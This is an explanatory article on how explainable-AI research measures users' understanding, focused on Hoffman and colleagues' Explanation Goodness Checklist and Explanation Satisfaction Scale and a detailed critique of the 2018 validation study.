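# Self-rated understanding of explanations: Hoffman's measures and their validity

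## What is the difference between feeling that one understands and showing it?

Explainable AI (XAI) is the branch of AI research that develops ways to give people reasons for, or descriptions of, an AI system's behaviour. The explanations are for people who have to live or work with an output they did not produce, such as a loan officer looking at a risk score or the applicant it counts against. An explanation succeeds when such a person understands something they did not understand before, so researchers who design explanations need a way to find out whether anyone did. They can ask people, which is quick, or test them, which takes longer to prepare and to complete. The best-known questionnaires come from the psychologist Robert Hoffman and colleagues, who published the Explanation Goodness Checklist (for independent researchers) and the Explanation Satisfaction Scale (for users) in 2018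 and revised them in 2023. The main question about these questionnaires is whether they can substitute for a test.

### One loan decision, explained

Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, asked participants to act as private lenders on a fictional crowd-lending platform. For each loan request, a model gave the risk that the borrower would miss a payment at some point. The model was a random forest, which pools the votes of many decision trees. It had 100 trees, too many for a person to read at once, so the explanation came from a separate method called SHAP. SHAP produces a feature attribution, which scores how much each input feature contributed to an output.

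SHAP starts from a base value, in this case 32%, the share of loan requests in the data that ended in default. It then gives each of the model's seven input features a contribution in percentage points, up or down, so that everything adds up to the model's output:

$$\text{predicted risk} = 32\% + c_1 + c_2 + \dots + c_7$$

The contributions are calculated with a method from game theory that treats the features as players who jointly produce the prediction. It credits each feature with its average effect across all the combinations of other features it could join. For one request on the platform, having three or more dependents lowered the applicant's predicted risk by 7 points. If the other six features had together added 12 points (an invented figure), the prediction would have been 37%. Participants saw this information as a row in a spreadsheet, with red cells for values that raised the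 predicted risk and blue cells for values that lowered it.

Readers can easily infer too much from such a row. The 7 points apply only to this applicant, and because features interact, having three dependents might count for more or less for another applicant. The row also doesn't show what would happen if a value changed. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people without machine-learning training about "Alex", an applicant for a higher credit-card limit whom a model had scored at 31. All nine correctly used the feature attribution to identify which features mattered most and whether each had helped or hurt. Four of them also used it to predict whether the score would rise or fall if a feature's value increased, which a feature attribution cannot show. One reasoned that because certain features had contributed negatively, their values must be low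 and Alex should raise them.

These four understood the explanation, in that they read it correctly, but they misunderstood the model. All four could sincerely answer yes to a rating item worded "did you understand?" if it didn't specify what they were supposed to have understood.

### Asking and testing

Perceived understanding is how well a person says they understand, usually given as a rating. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*, reviewed 97 user studies and found that researchers mostly measure it with a questionnaire after the task, sometimes with a single statement such as "I understand this decision algorithm". In a five-point version, the score is the user's agreement with the statement, from 1 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly).

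Plain agreement items leave users to set their own standard, so two users who both pick 4 may mean quite different things. Chromik and colleagues tried to give users a common standard by explaining three levels of their seven-point scale in advance. Level 1 meant that users thought they could name the features the model had access to and what it predicted. Level 4 meant that they thought they knew the relative importance of the features, and level 7 that they thought they also knew the weight of individual values and how these might interact.

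Demonstrated understanding is the understanding a person shows on a test with checkable answers. The most common test is forward simulation, in which the person predicts what the AI will output for a new case. On the lending platform, participants saw a loan request without its risk score, were asked "What do you think will the ML predict?" and chose one of five ranges, from 0–20% up to 81–100%. The right answer is whatever the model outputs, even if the model is wrong about the borrower. Six of the eight test questions took this form, and the other two asked which of three requests had the highest or the lowest predicted risk. Someone guessing at random would get 6 × 1/5 + 2 × 1/3, or about 1.9, answers right on average, so a score of 2 out of 8 is almost no evidence of understanding.

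Counterfactual simulation is a more demanding test, in which the user changes an input so that the AI's output changes. In *Rules or Weights?*, Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) gave 340 people both kinds of task. Accuracy was lower on the counterfactual one, which they attributed to the need to reason backwards from the outcome. How much understanding a person demonstrates therefore depends on the test the researcher chooses.

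A deeper limitation is that forward simulation tests "knowing how" more than "knowing that". Buschmeier, Buhl and colleagues (2023) separate these in *Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations*, where "knowing how" is understanding a person can put to use and "knowing that" is understanding a person can put into words. *Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-based XAI Systems* (2024) explicitly equates objective understanding with a functional grasp of the system, enough to predict its behaviour, partly because structural knowledge of the inner workings is harder to measure.

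A person can predict an AI's outputs without being able to describe the pattern it uses. In an experiment reported in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a simulated AI sorted curves into two classes according to whether one short stretch held a peak or a valley, and a heatmap marked the stretch that mattered. Of the 51 participants who received fully correct heatmaps, 23 correctly predicted at least 16 of the 20 test cases. Only 12 of those 23 could afterwards name the pattern; nine named a wrong one and two named none. Some of them may have known more than they could say, since the shape of an abstract curve is hard to describe. Still, which participants a researcher counted as understanding the AI would have depended on which task the researcher used.

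A test can miss a person's understanding or count a narrow skill as broader understanding. A self-rating can be wrong for a different reason, since nothing in it ensures that the answer is true. Rong and colleagues note that perceived and actual understanding often differ.

### Why satisfaction was supposed to matter

In *Metrics for Explainable AI*, Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018) turn the expectation that a satisfied user is also an informed one into a process model of explaining. In this model, instruction gives the user an initial mental model, a working picture of the task and the AI system. Experience with the system, including its explanations, refines that picture. A better picture should then lead to better performance and to appropriate trust, which rises or falls depending on whether the system deserves it.

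The paper introduces this chain with the words "by hypothesis", and any of its links could be false. The first link is that good explanations that satisfy users enable a good mental model, which then enables the rest. This is less obvious than it looks, because Hoffman and colleagues define satisfaction as the degree to which users *feel* that they understand the system. The link therefore holds only if explanations that leave people feeling that they understand also leave them with a more accurate picture. Only a study that measures both perceived and demonstrated understanding can support this.

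It is open to dispute whether satisfaction results from understanding or helps to produce it. Baer and colleagues cite Hoffman's work among the models in which people are satisfied because they have understood. Both views predict that satisfied users will tend to do better on tests, but they differ on what happens if a designer raises satisfaction in another way, such as with a tidier layout. Test scores should also rise if satisfaction helps to produce understanding, but they need not if it is only a by-product, in which case the rating is no longer a useful sign of understanding.

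Hoffman and colleagues are more critical of the diagram in *Measures for explainable AI* (2023), where they call it "deficient" as a psychological model and keep it mainly as a guide to what to measure. They add that people may report satisfaction even when their understanding is piecemeal or flawed. They also restate the diagram's later links as hypotheses that satisfying explanations will improve users' performance, and that performance will depend on how correct and complete users' mental models are.

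Some evidence counts against those later links. *Measures for explainable AI* cites a 1988 study by Berry and Broadbent in which people could run a simulated industrial process well while understanding it poorly or wrongly. Shymanski (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, cites Buçinca and colleagues' argument that neither subjective ratings nor tests of the mental model predict well how a human and an AI perform as a team. Someone who cares about performance should probably measure it directly.

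### What makes a questionnaire trustworthy

Before anyone can test the first link, the rating itself has to measure something. Psychologists treat this as two problems. Reliability is how consistently a questionnaire measures whatever it measures. For a set of items that users answer once, the usual index is Cronbach's alpha:

$$\alpha = \frac{k}{k-1}\left(1 - \frac{\sum s_i^2}{s_T^2}\right)$$

Here *k* is the number of items, each *s<sub>i</sub>*² is the variance of one item across users, and *s<sub>T</sub>*² is the variance of users' total scores. If the items are uncorrelated, the variance of the total equals the sum of the item variances, and alpha is zero. If users who score high on one item also score high on the rest, the variance of the total is larger than that sum, and alpha rises towards 1. Seven items with equal variances and a correlation of .5 between every pair give an alpha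 of .875, which most researchers would consider acceptable.

A high alpha is a modest achievement. If every user of the lending platform answered all seven items according to how much they liked the colour scheme, alpha would be very high, but the scores would lack validity. Validity is how far the evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the thing it is named after. There are several kinds of such evidence, and a questionnaire can do well on one and badly on another.

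Content validity is the extent to which a scale's items cover the concept and leave out what does not belong to it. Researchers usually assess it by asking experts to judge each item. This method is quick, but it provides evidence only about the wording, since experts can judge the items without any user reading an explanation.

Testing known-groups validity does require answers from users. The researcher takes cases already known to differ, such as the loan explanation above and a version with its contributions scrambled, and checks whether the scale separates them. Hoffman and colleagues call this check "discriminant validity", but psychometricians generally use that term for whether a scale is distinct from measures of other things, which is how it is used from here on. For example, a satisfaction scale whose scores correlated at .95 with scores on a trust questionnaire would have poor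 discriminant validity, because there would be little reason to believe that the two measure separate quantities.

Criterion validity is agreement with an outside standard. If a rating is meant to stand in for understanding, the obvious standard is a test such as forward simulation. Hoffman's scale is meant to measure a feeling, so a poor correlation with test scores would not prove that it measures the feeling badly. But it would seriously weaken a researcher's claim that high ratings show that users understood the model.

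### Two ways for a rating to be right

"Agreement" with a test can mean two things. In an example with invented numbers, eight users in two groups of four take an eight-question test like the one on the lending platform. Before seeing the result, each user says how many answers they expect to have right.

| User | Expected | Correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Group 1** | | | |
| A | 6 | 3 | +3 |
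| B | 6 | 4 | +2 |
| C | 5 | 2 | +3 |
| D | 7 | 5 | +2 |
| **Group 2** | | | |
| E | 3 | 5 | −2 |
| F | 4 | 2 | +2 |
| G | 5 | 3 | +2 |
| H | 2 | 4 | −2 |

Overall bias is the average gap between how well people think they did and how well they did. Group 1 expected 6 correct answers on average and got 3.5, a bias of +2.5, which is large for an eight-question test. Relative accuracy is whether people who rate their understanding higher also score higher, usually expressed as a correlation. Group 1's relative accuracy is excellent. User D had the highest expected and actual scores, user C had the lowest of both, and the correlation is about .95.

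Group 2 is the reverse. Its members expected an average score of 3.5 and got an average of 3.5, so the bias is zero. But each member was off by two, and the errors cancel in the average. The two who expected the most scored the least, and the correlation between expected and actual scores is −.6.

The correlation does not measure overconfidence, since it would be the same if everyone in Group 1 had expected one answer fewer. The members of Group 2 could have swapped expectations in any way and the bias would still be zero, so the bias does not show who understood. Which figure matters depends on the decision. A trainer who wants to find the users who need more help can use Group 1's ratings, because they rank the users correctly. A bank deciding whether its loan officers know the model well enough to overrule it cannot rely on those ratings, because all four people in the group thought they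 knew much more than they did.

The choice of question also limits what a study can find. The users in the table gave their expectations in correct answers, the same unit as the test. A rating of 4 on "I understand this decision algorithm" is not in that unit, so subtracting a test score from it is meaningless. Agreement items can be correlated with a test, but they don't directly measure bias. Chromik and colleagues avoided this problem by asking the same people to rate their understanding before a test and again after seeing their results, then looking for a drop between the two ratings. Such a drop indicates the illusion of explanatory depth, the tendency to think one understands how something works until asked to explain it or tested on it.

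## What do Hoffman's measures ask, and who answers them?

The Explanation Goodness Checklist and the Explanation Satisfaction Scale came out of a research programme on explainable AI that DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, funded from 2017 to 2021. Before any team started work, Gunning (2016) set out DARPA's plan for evaluating explanations in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a briefing for prospective applicants. The plan was to measure user satisfaction with two ratings, one of an explanation's clarity and one of its utility. Users' understanding of the system, including whether they could predict what it would do, came under a separate heading, "mental model". Task performance and trust also had their own headings.

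DARPA eventually chose eleven teams to build explainable systems and a twelfth, Hoffman's, to work on the psychology of explanation. Hoffman's team had members from the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, Michigan Technological University and the company MacroCognition. They reviewed what philosophers and psychologists had written about explanation and advised the other teams on evaluation. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a literature review for the programme, recorded whether the researchers in each earlier study had evaluated the "goodness" of the explanations. DARPA's 2016 plan did not include goodness, but Gunning and Aha's *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (2019) lists it as a separate measure alongside satisfaction. Hoffman and colleagues write that they arrived at the distinction between goodness and satisfaction through their own empirical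 work.

### The items

The Satisfaction Scale and the Goodness Checklist cover the same seven attributes, which Hoffman and colleagues took from psychological research, including work on people's trust in machines. The table paraphrases both, using the longer 2018 version of the scale.

| Attribute | Goodness Checklist (yes or no) | Satisfaction Scale (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Understandability | It helps me understand how the system works | It has left me understanding how the system works |
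| Feeling of satisfaction | It is satisfying | It is satisfying |
| Detail | It is detailed enough | It is detailed enough |
| Completeness | It is complete enough | It seems complete |
| Usefulness | It helps me know how to use the system | (a) It tells me how to use the system; (b) it is useful for my goals |
| Accuracy | It tells me how accurate or reliable the system is | It shows me how accurate the system is |
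| Trust | It tells me how trustworthy the system is | It lets me judge when to trust the system and when not to |

Two items on the scale are about usefulness, one on whether the explanation tells people how to use the system and the other on whether it is useful for their goals. A person could easily answer them differently. For example, a rejected loan applicant doesn't operate the bank's model, so an explanation can't sensibly tell them how to use it, but it could still be useful for getting a loan next time.

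The accuracy items are about whether the explanation conveys how often the *system* is right, so an explanation that truthfully warns users about a poor model deserves a high rating. The items are easy to misread as being about whether the explanation itself is correct, but neither list has an item on that.

Most of the items also refer to how the system works in general. Hoffman and colleagues call this "global" understanding and distinguish it from "local" understanding of how the system reached one particular decision. The row of red and blue cells on the lending platform is a local explanation. A lender who has seen only that row and has to rate "I understand how the system works" can answer about the whole model, which the row barely describes, or can answer as if the item were "I understand how it scored this applicant". Researchers can't tell from the rating which the lender did. They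 can reduce the problem by rewording the item to name the decision, but then they aren't using quite the same scale.

### The intended raters

The checklist is for researchers or domain experts who judge an explanation on its own, outside any task. Hoffman and colleagues call this an *a priori* judgment. Developers can use the list while designing a system, to build the good features in. Other researchers can use it later to evaluate the system's explanations. They should not have created the system, because they are judging whether its creators are right to call the explanations good.

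Users answer the scale after they have worked with the system and received at least one explanation from it. Their judgment is *a posteriori* and depends on context, because what counts as an explanation varies with what a person needs and already knows. An explanation can therefore do well on the checklist and still leave its users dissatisfied. *How to Measure Human-AI Prediction Accuracy in Explainable AI Systems* (2024) describes the same division as one between analytical evaluation, in which researchers compare an explanation with accepted criteria, and empirical evaluation, in which the people who use explanations try them out on a task.

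Hoffman and colleagues leave open how much experience users need beyond that first explanation. They are stricter about their Trust Scale, which in 2018 they recommended only for people with considerable experience of the system. Researchers have given the Satisfaction Scale at different points. In *Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots* (2026), participants answered seven items adapted from the scale after every trial with a robot. In *Tell me more* (2024), participants answered six items once, after finishing a conversation with a chatbot. The researchers noted that the scale was not really meant for a whole experience of this kind, but it was the most applicable quantitative measure they could find.

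Researchers also do not always keep to the division between raters. Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2022), in *Toward Policy Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested explanations of how several AI agents cooperate on tasks such as search and rescue. They asked users for subjective ratings on what they called Hoffman's "explanation goodness metrics". Hoffman calls users' ratings satisfaction, so a reader who took the label literally would wrongly think that independent judges had approved the explanations.

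### Two completed sheets

Suppose a researcher from another laboratory applies the checklist to the loan explanation. The invented answers are yes for four items (understandability, satisfaction, detail and usefulness) and no for three (completeness, accuracy and trust). The row doesn't show how the features interact or how often the model is wrong. Hoffman and colleagues give no pass mark and no instruction to count the yeses, and the individual noes are probably more useful than the count. Telling lenders the model's error rate could address two of them.

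A lender who has used the platform then fills in the 2018 scale, where 5 means "I agree strongly" and 1 means "I disagree strongly":

| Item | Answer |
|---|---|
| Understand how it works | 5 |
| Satisfying | 4 |
| Detailed enough | 4 |
| Seems complete | 3 |
| Tells me how to use it | 4 |
| Useful for my goals | 4 |
| Shows how accurate it is | 2 |
| When to trust and not trust | 2 |

The total is 28 out of 40, or an average of 3.5 per item. Hoffman and colleagues don't prescribe either calculation, but the means in their 2018 analysis must be means of total scores because they are far above 5.

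Hoffman and colleagues' 2023 article, *Measures for explainable AI*, also leaves open whether a score of 3.5 is good. It distinguishes a measure from a metric, which is a threshold for turning a score into a verdict such as "acceptable". It gives the example of surgeons, for whom a success rate just under 90% might be a cause for concern in carpal tunnel surgery, while 90% would be miraculous in spinal surgery. On this view, thresholds come from policy and depend on the application. This is reasonable, but a developer can learn very little from a single score of 3.5. The scale is more informative when comparable users rate two explanations of the same system, since the developer can then see which scores higher and on which items.

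### Seven items or eight?

The scale began as a pool of nine items. One stated that the explanation contained irrelevant details, and it was the only item where agreement counted against the explanation. Hoffman and colleagues dropped it after many of the experts who reviewed the pool found it confusing. The remaining eight items are in the appendix of the 2018 paper. All eight are favourable statements, so a user who agrees with everything out of politeness or haste gets the same score as one who is fully satisfied, and a reversed item would have helped to tell them apart.

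The 2023 article prints only seven items. It omits the one on when to trust the system, and the first item now begins "From the explanation, I know how" instead of "I understand how". The article still lists trustworthiness among the attributes behind the scale, so the omission may be an oversight. Hoffman and colleagues may instead have wanted to leave trust to the Trust Scale, but the 2018 paper had a Trust Scale too, and none of that scale's eight items measures the same thing. Those items cover, for example, whether users are confident in the system or find it predictable. The missing item is about whether users can tell when they should trust the system and when they shouldn't. Giving users this ability was one of DARPA's stated aims. The 2016 briefing describes an ideal user who can say "I know when to trust you".

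Dropping an item also changes scores. Without the trust item, the lender's total is 26 out of 35 and the average rises from 3.5 to about 3.7, although the lender's opinions are the same. The 2023 article describes "a 1–5 scale" but lists the answers from "I agree strongly" down to "I disagree strongly", so a researcher could code strong agreement as 1 and give the same lender an average of about 2.3 instead of 3.7. The 2018 appendix avoids this ambiguity by printing the numbers above the answers.

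Later studies have used both versions and several hybrids. *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026) reprints eight items, including the one on when to trust the model. *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025) also used eight, in German translation, but its first item uses the word "know", as in the 2023 version. *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (2025) prints the seven 2023 items word for word, but puts them on a seven-point scale and credits them to a different framework. An average of 4 is above the midpoint of a five-point scale but at the midpoint of a seven-point one. Comparing "Explanation Satisfaction" across papers therefore requires checking the items and response options in each.

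### Does the checklist describe the explanation or its reader?

According to Hoffman and colleagues, the checklist refers to properties of explanations. Some items fit this description, since a judge could compare the loan row with a full account of the model and decide how much is missing. But "helps me understand" and "is satisfying" describe a reaction, and the word "me" makes it the judge's own. A researcher who has read hundreds of feature attributions may find the loan row clear when a first-time lender does not. The researcher could try to answer on the lender's behalf but would be guessing, and users can already answer for themselves on the scale.

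The two lists are so similar that *XEQ Scale for Evaluating XAI Experience Quality* (2024) describes the scale as the user-centred variant of the checklist. This overlap is useful. If outside researchers tick "complete" and most users disagree, the developers know which quality the two groups judge differently, which they would not learn from unrelated questions. Agreement between the groups is less informative, since both may be reacting to the same fluent text or attractive chart.

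Hoffman and colleagues could have included more items about the explanation itself. The checklist has no items on succinctness or on fidelity, which is whether an explanation is true to the system it describes. Hoffman's 2019 slides, *Conceptual Model and Measurement Issues for Explainable AI*, name both among the criteria for goodness in the research literature. *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2021) traces fidelity back to a 1993 proposal by Swartout and Moore, and says only that the checklist "might serve as one means" of evaluating goodness.

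The absence of fidelity from the checklist is serious. Suppose a programming error shuffles the contributions in the loan row, so that the 7 points for having dependents appear next to the applicant's income. The row still contains as many features and numbers as before, and a judge who sees nothing else could give it the same seven answers. A careful judge might refuse to say that a false explanation "helps me understand", but would need access to the model to discover that it was false, and the checklist doesn't require that access.

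### One item on understanding

The Satisfaction Scale is more consistent than the checklist because it explicitly asks for reactions. However, Hoffman uses "satisfaction" to mean a feeling of understanding, and few of the scale's items are about understanding. Only the first is directly about that feeling. A user who strongly disagreed with that item and strongly agreed with the other seven would score 36 out of 40.

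Such a user would be unusual. People may feel they understand because an explanation seems detailed and complete, in which case the items on detail and completeness measure the same feeling indirectly. This is less plausible for the items on how to use the system and on users' goals, as plenty of people can use a microwave oven for everything they want without feeling that they know how it works. A researcher interested in perceived understanding should report the first item separately, because a better average on the whole scale could come entirely from the others.

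In the pool that the experts reviewed, the first item began "I understand this explanation", but in the published scale it begins "From the explanation, I understand how". The published wording sets a higher standard. The four people who misunderstood the model behind Alex's credit-card score could truthfully have agreed only with the earlier wording.

### The case for judging explanations in bulk

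Dodge and Burnett (2020), of Oregon State University, which had a team in DARPA's programme, think that the field has neglected goodness. In *Position*, they contrast it with satisfaction in three respects. Only satisfaction is relative to a task. Users judge satisfaction, while researchers judge goodness; ideally these researchers have no stake in the system, but in practice they are "often the designers themselves". Researchers can assess goodness at any time, but users can judge satisfaction only after the task is over.

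Dodge and Burnett use "satisfaction" more broadly than Hoffman does. They include tests in which users predict what an AI will do, which measure demonstrated understanding rather than a feeling, so their objections apply to user studies in general. They object that results depend heavily on the participants and the cases. In an experiment by their group, some of an AI agent's decisions were so easy that nearly everyone predicted them even without an explanation, and others were so hard that almost nobody did even with one. They also object that users see very little of a system. In a two-hour session of that experiment, participants saw 14 decisions by an agent that had trained for 30,000 episodes.

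The alternative is to evaluate the template that produces the explanations, which is a fixed text with gaps that software fills in for each case. Dodge and Burnett use a template from an earlier study, in which a model predicted whether offenders would reoffend and the explanation gave the number of matching people in the training data who had reoffended. For one offender, the model predicted "likely to reoffend", but the explanation showed that 2 of the 8 matching people, or 25%, had done so, which is evidence against the prediction. This could happen because the explanations were based on similar people, while the model made its predictions in a different way.

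A user who sees only a few explanations will rarely come across one like this, and their satisfaction ratings will depend on whether they do. Dodge and Burnett instead ran the template on a whole set of test cases and plotted the percentages. Many were close to 100%, which a user might find convincing. Others were around 50%, which supports neither prediction, and some were close to zero.

Dodge and Burnett then considered a deliberately bad replacement template that reports only how many matching people reoffended. It can never contradict a prediction of reoffending, because it leaves out the matching people who did not reoffend. They expect most people to judge the new template worse overall, but concede that they cannot measure how much worse. Hoffman's checklist would hardly help. A judge who noticed the omission could change the answer on completeness from yes to no, which would not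 show how much worse the template is, and a judge who saw only the new text might not notice the omission.

Dodge and Burnett argue convincingly that explanations need to be looked at in bulk, but their argument gives less support to the checklist as it stands. Nobody will fill in seven answers for each of several thousand explanations, and it was a chart of percentages that exposed the problem. They call for more rigorous methods of assessing goodness, though they still consider user studies well suited to assessing one or a few explanations.

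### Satisfied users with flawed understanding

A better checklist or a larger sample of explanations would not reveal what users have learned. In 2023, Hoffman and colleagues added a note to their 2018 definition of satisfaction, warning that satisfied people may have a piecemeal or flawed understanding. The note cites diSessa's 1993 work on how people think about physics. They also changed "understand" to "sufficiently understand" in the definition. What counts as sufficient depends on the user's purpose. For example, a lender who wants a rough idea of why a loan looks risky can be fully satisfied by an explanation that would leave an auditor with many questions.

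## How well was the Explanation Satisfaction Scale validated?

Most of the evidence that the Satisfaction Scale measures a feeling of understanding comes from a small study in the 2018 paper. Hoffman and colleagues asked experts to vote on the candidate items, calculated the scale's reliability, and had eight volunteers use it to rate good and bad explanations. They concluded that the results "show that the ES [Explanation Satisfaction] scale is valid". The study did not cover the Goodness Checklist.

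Psychologists usually ask for more than this. *Content Validation Guidelines* (2024) treats content validation as one step among several, alongside checks of reliability, convergent validity (agreement with other measures of the same thing), discriminant validity, criterion validity and factor structure (whether people's answers group together as the scale's designers intended). Of these other checks, Hoffman and colleagues report only reliability. The result they call discriminant validity comes from a different kind of check.

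### The vote at a DARPA meeting

Thirty-five people at a DARPA meeting of XAI researchers rated each of the nine candidate items as "essential" for measuring explanation satisfaction, "useful but not essential", or "not necessary". Fifteen identified as computer scientists and three as psychologists, so the panel knew more about building AI systems than about measuring feelings.

Hoffman and colleagues summarised the votes with the content validity ratio, which Lawshe proposed in 1975:

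$$\text{CVR} = \frac{n - N/2}{N/2}$$

Here *N* is the number of voters and *n* is the number who voted "essential". The ratio is 1 if everyone did, 0 if half did and −1 if nobody did. A "useful" vote counts against an item as much as a "not necessary" vote, because the ratio identifies the items that a scale needs.

Hoffman and colleagues cite Lawshe but also counted the "useful" votes in *n*. The table shows the effect on three invented items with 35 voters each.

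| Essential | Useful | Not necessary | Lawshe's count | Hoffman's count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 5 | 5 | .43 | .71 |
| 15 | 10 | 10 | −.14 | .43 |
| 0 | 25 | 10 | −1.00 | .43 |

On Hoffman's count, an item that nobody considers essential can get the same ratio, .43, as an item that 15 people consider essential. If everyone voted at random, about two thirds of the votes would be "essential" or "useful", and the ratio would be about +.33 on Hoffman's count, compared with about −.33 on Lawshe's.

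Hoffman and colleagues report averages of .43 for people with PhDs, .43 for those who called themselves researchers, .57 for "others" and .60 for computer scientists. An average of .43 means that just over 71% of a group's votes were "essential" or "useful", compared with the 67% expected from random circling. The averages may include the item on irrelevant details that Hoffman and colleagues later dropped. If so, the remaining eight items probably did somewhat better.

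Hoffman and colleagues took a 2014 paper by Ayre and Scally to mean that the average should be at least .50. Two of the four groups averaged less than that. Hoffman and colleagues still described the results as "reasonably high agreement", given their relatively large sample.

The appeal to sample size is partly justified. If 35 voters each tossed a coin to decide whether to vote "essential", an item would get 23 or more such votes less than 5% of the time, and 23 votes give a ratio of only .31. A smaller panel would need a higher ratio to meet the same 5% threshold. But a coin toss is the wrong comparison when "useful" votes also count, because a voter who chooses at random among the three options then supports the item two times in three. Meeting the threshold then takes 29 supporting votes out of 35, a ratio of .66.

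That figure applies to a single item, and Hoffman and colleagues published only averages, which can hide a weak item among strong ones. *Quality of explanation of xAI from the prespective of Italian end-users* (2025), which translated a rival questionnaire, applied a cut-off of .49, based on the number of experts, to each item and removed one that failed. Hoffman and colleagues did screen individual items, but they kept any item that more than half of voters called essential or useful. An item with random votes would pass that screen about 98% of the time.

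None of this shows that the items are bad, and most of them look like sensible things to ask someone who has just received an explanation. But the vote adds little to that impression. Lawshe's own count, which uses only the "essential" votes, might have added more. Hoffman and colleagues had those votes but did not publish them separately.

### An alpha of .86, but from whom?

For reliability, Hoffman and colleagues report a Cronbach's alpha of .86. They also report that the average correlation between pairs of items was .71, and that the correlations between single items and the whole scale ranged from .41 to .76. These figures do not fit together. When items have equal variances, alpha depends only on the number of items, *k*, and the average correlation between them, *r̄*:

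$$\alpha = \frac{k\bar{r}}{1 + (k-1)\bar{r}}$$

Eight items with an average correlation of .71 give an alpha of 5.68/5.97, or about .95. An alpha of .86 requires an average correlation of only about .43. Unequal item variances could explain the difference, but some items would need several times the spread of others, which is unlikely when every item has the same few answer options.

The item-total correlations suggest that the .71 is the mistake. If pairs of items correlated at .71 on average, at least one item would have to correlate with the rest of the scale at about .82 or higher, but the highest reported value is .76. An average of .43 fits the reported range well. The .71 may be the average correlation between an item and the total score (with that item included), which is .71 when pairs of items correlate at .43 on average. Someone may have copied the wrong line of output, though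 only the original data could confirm this.

The alpha of .86 is probably correct for some set of answers, but the paper does not make clear which. The paper reports it directly after the expert vote and, up to that point, has not mentioned anyone filling in the scale as a user. If Hoffman and colleagues calculated alpha from the 35 experts' votes, it shows that experts who considered one item essential tended to say the same about the others. It does not show whether users answer the questionnaire consistently.

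The alpha of .86 may instead come from the eight volunteers who later rated good and bad explanations. Their answers would at least be suitable for calculating alpha, but with eight people, the 95% confidence interval would run from roughly .6 to .97. Mixing good and bad explanations also tends to raise alpha, because ratings on all the items rise for the good ones and fall for the bad ones. The items could correlate less strongly when everyone rates the same explanation, as users of the lending platform would.

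### Eight volunteers rate good and bad explanations

Only the third step clearly involved people using the scale to rate explanations. The volunteers were students and junior researchers at Hoffman's institute. The explanations covered how cruise control works, how computers predict hurricanes and how mobile phones find directions. A small group of experts wrote explanations they considered good, and Hoffman's team wrote bad ones, which they describe as sparse, with irrelevant details and some incorrect statements.

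This is a test of known-groups validity, although the paper calls it discriminant validity. To test discriminant validity in the usual sense, Hoffman and colleagues could have compared the scale with their Trust Scale, but they don't report the correlation between the two.

The average score was 42.75 for the good explanations (standard deviation 3.40) and 30.00 for the bad ones (standard deviation 11.46). The difference of 12.75 points is 1.5 times the pooled standard deviation of 8.45 (Cohen's *d* = 1.5), which is a very large effect. Hoffman and colleagues describe the result as "only marginally significant" (*p* < .08).

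Two of the printed numbers are wrong or need explaining. The first is the test statistic, *F*(1,6) = .455. *F* compares the variation between groups with the variation within them, and a value this low would give a *p* of about .5, which is no evidence of a difference. If four volunteers rated good explanations and the other four rated bad ones, the printed means and standard deviations give an *F* of 4.55 and a *p* just under .08. That *p* matches the reported one, so the decimal point in the printed *F* is almost certainly in the wrong place.

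The mean of 42.75 is also a problem, because eight items with a maximum of 5 points each cannot add up to more than 40. Hoffman and colleagues say that the volunteers used the version that resulted from the expert vote, which should have had eight items. The simplest explanation is that the volunteers answered all nine candidate items, for a maximum of 45. A different set of response options or a total over several explanations would also explain it. The paper also describes three topics but a design with only two, so readers can't tell which explanations the volunteers rated.

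If the maximum was 45, the good explanations lost only 2.25 points on average across the nine items. One item was about whether the explanation conveyed how accurate the system is, and none of the three good explanations contains information about accuracy. Either the volunteers deducted almost all of those points on that item, or some of them credited the explanations with information they didn't contain. The bad explanations averaged 3.3 per item, slightly above neutral.

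The decimal error does not affect the conclusion, but the small sample does. With four people per group, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −2 to +27 points, so the scale might separate good explanations from bad ones by a wide margin or not at all. Scores for the bad explanations also varied widely (SD = 11.46), so at least one of their four raters may have been quite satisfied.

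That would not be surprising, given what they read. In the bad hurricane explanation, the computer looks through a database of past hurricanes and picks the path most often taken by storms that started in the same place. The good explanation instead describes dividing the atmosphere into small regions and calculating what passes between them. But the bad one is clear and complete enough to satisfy someone who doesn't know how hurricane paths are predicted.

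The bad cruise-control explanation has the opposite fault. It is full of technical detail, such as a "bidirectional screw-drive electric motor", and it says the device tries to hold the engine's speed, whereas the good version refers to the car's speed. A simplified version of this text reappears in *Measures for explainable AI* under the heading "Expert's explanation", as an example for learners to criticise.

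The bad explanations therefore differ from the good ones in several ways, including accuracy, technical language and amount of information. Even with a hundred volunteers, a clear difference in ratings would not show which of these caused it. A scale that measured only readability could pass this test if the bad texts were hard enough to read. Developers usually need to compare more similar explanations, such as two layouts of the same feature attribution. The volunteers also had no system to use, although Hoffman and colleagues intend the scale for people who have used one.

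### Reliability in later studies

Later studies have produced lower alphas from larger or better-described samples. In *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI*, 196 people answered eight items in German, and alpha was .746. *Explaining AI Without Code* reports .74 for eight items, though from only 20 people. Both exceed .7, which researchers commonly accept as adequate. By the formula above, these alphas imply an average correlation between items of about .27, compared with .43 for an alpha of .86.

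An alpha of about .75 does not show that the items measure one thing. Suppose four of the eight items measure one feeling and the other four measure an unrelated one. If items correlate at .65 within each set and at zero between the sets, the average correlation across all 28 pairs is about .28, and alpha is about .76. A researcher who looked only at alpha would accept the scale and add up the scores, although each total would mix two unrelated feelings.

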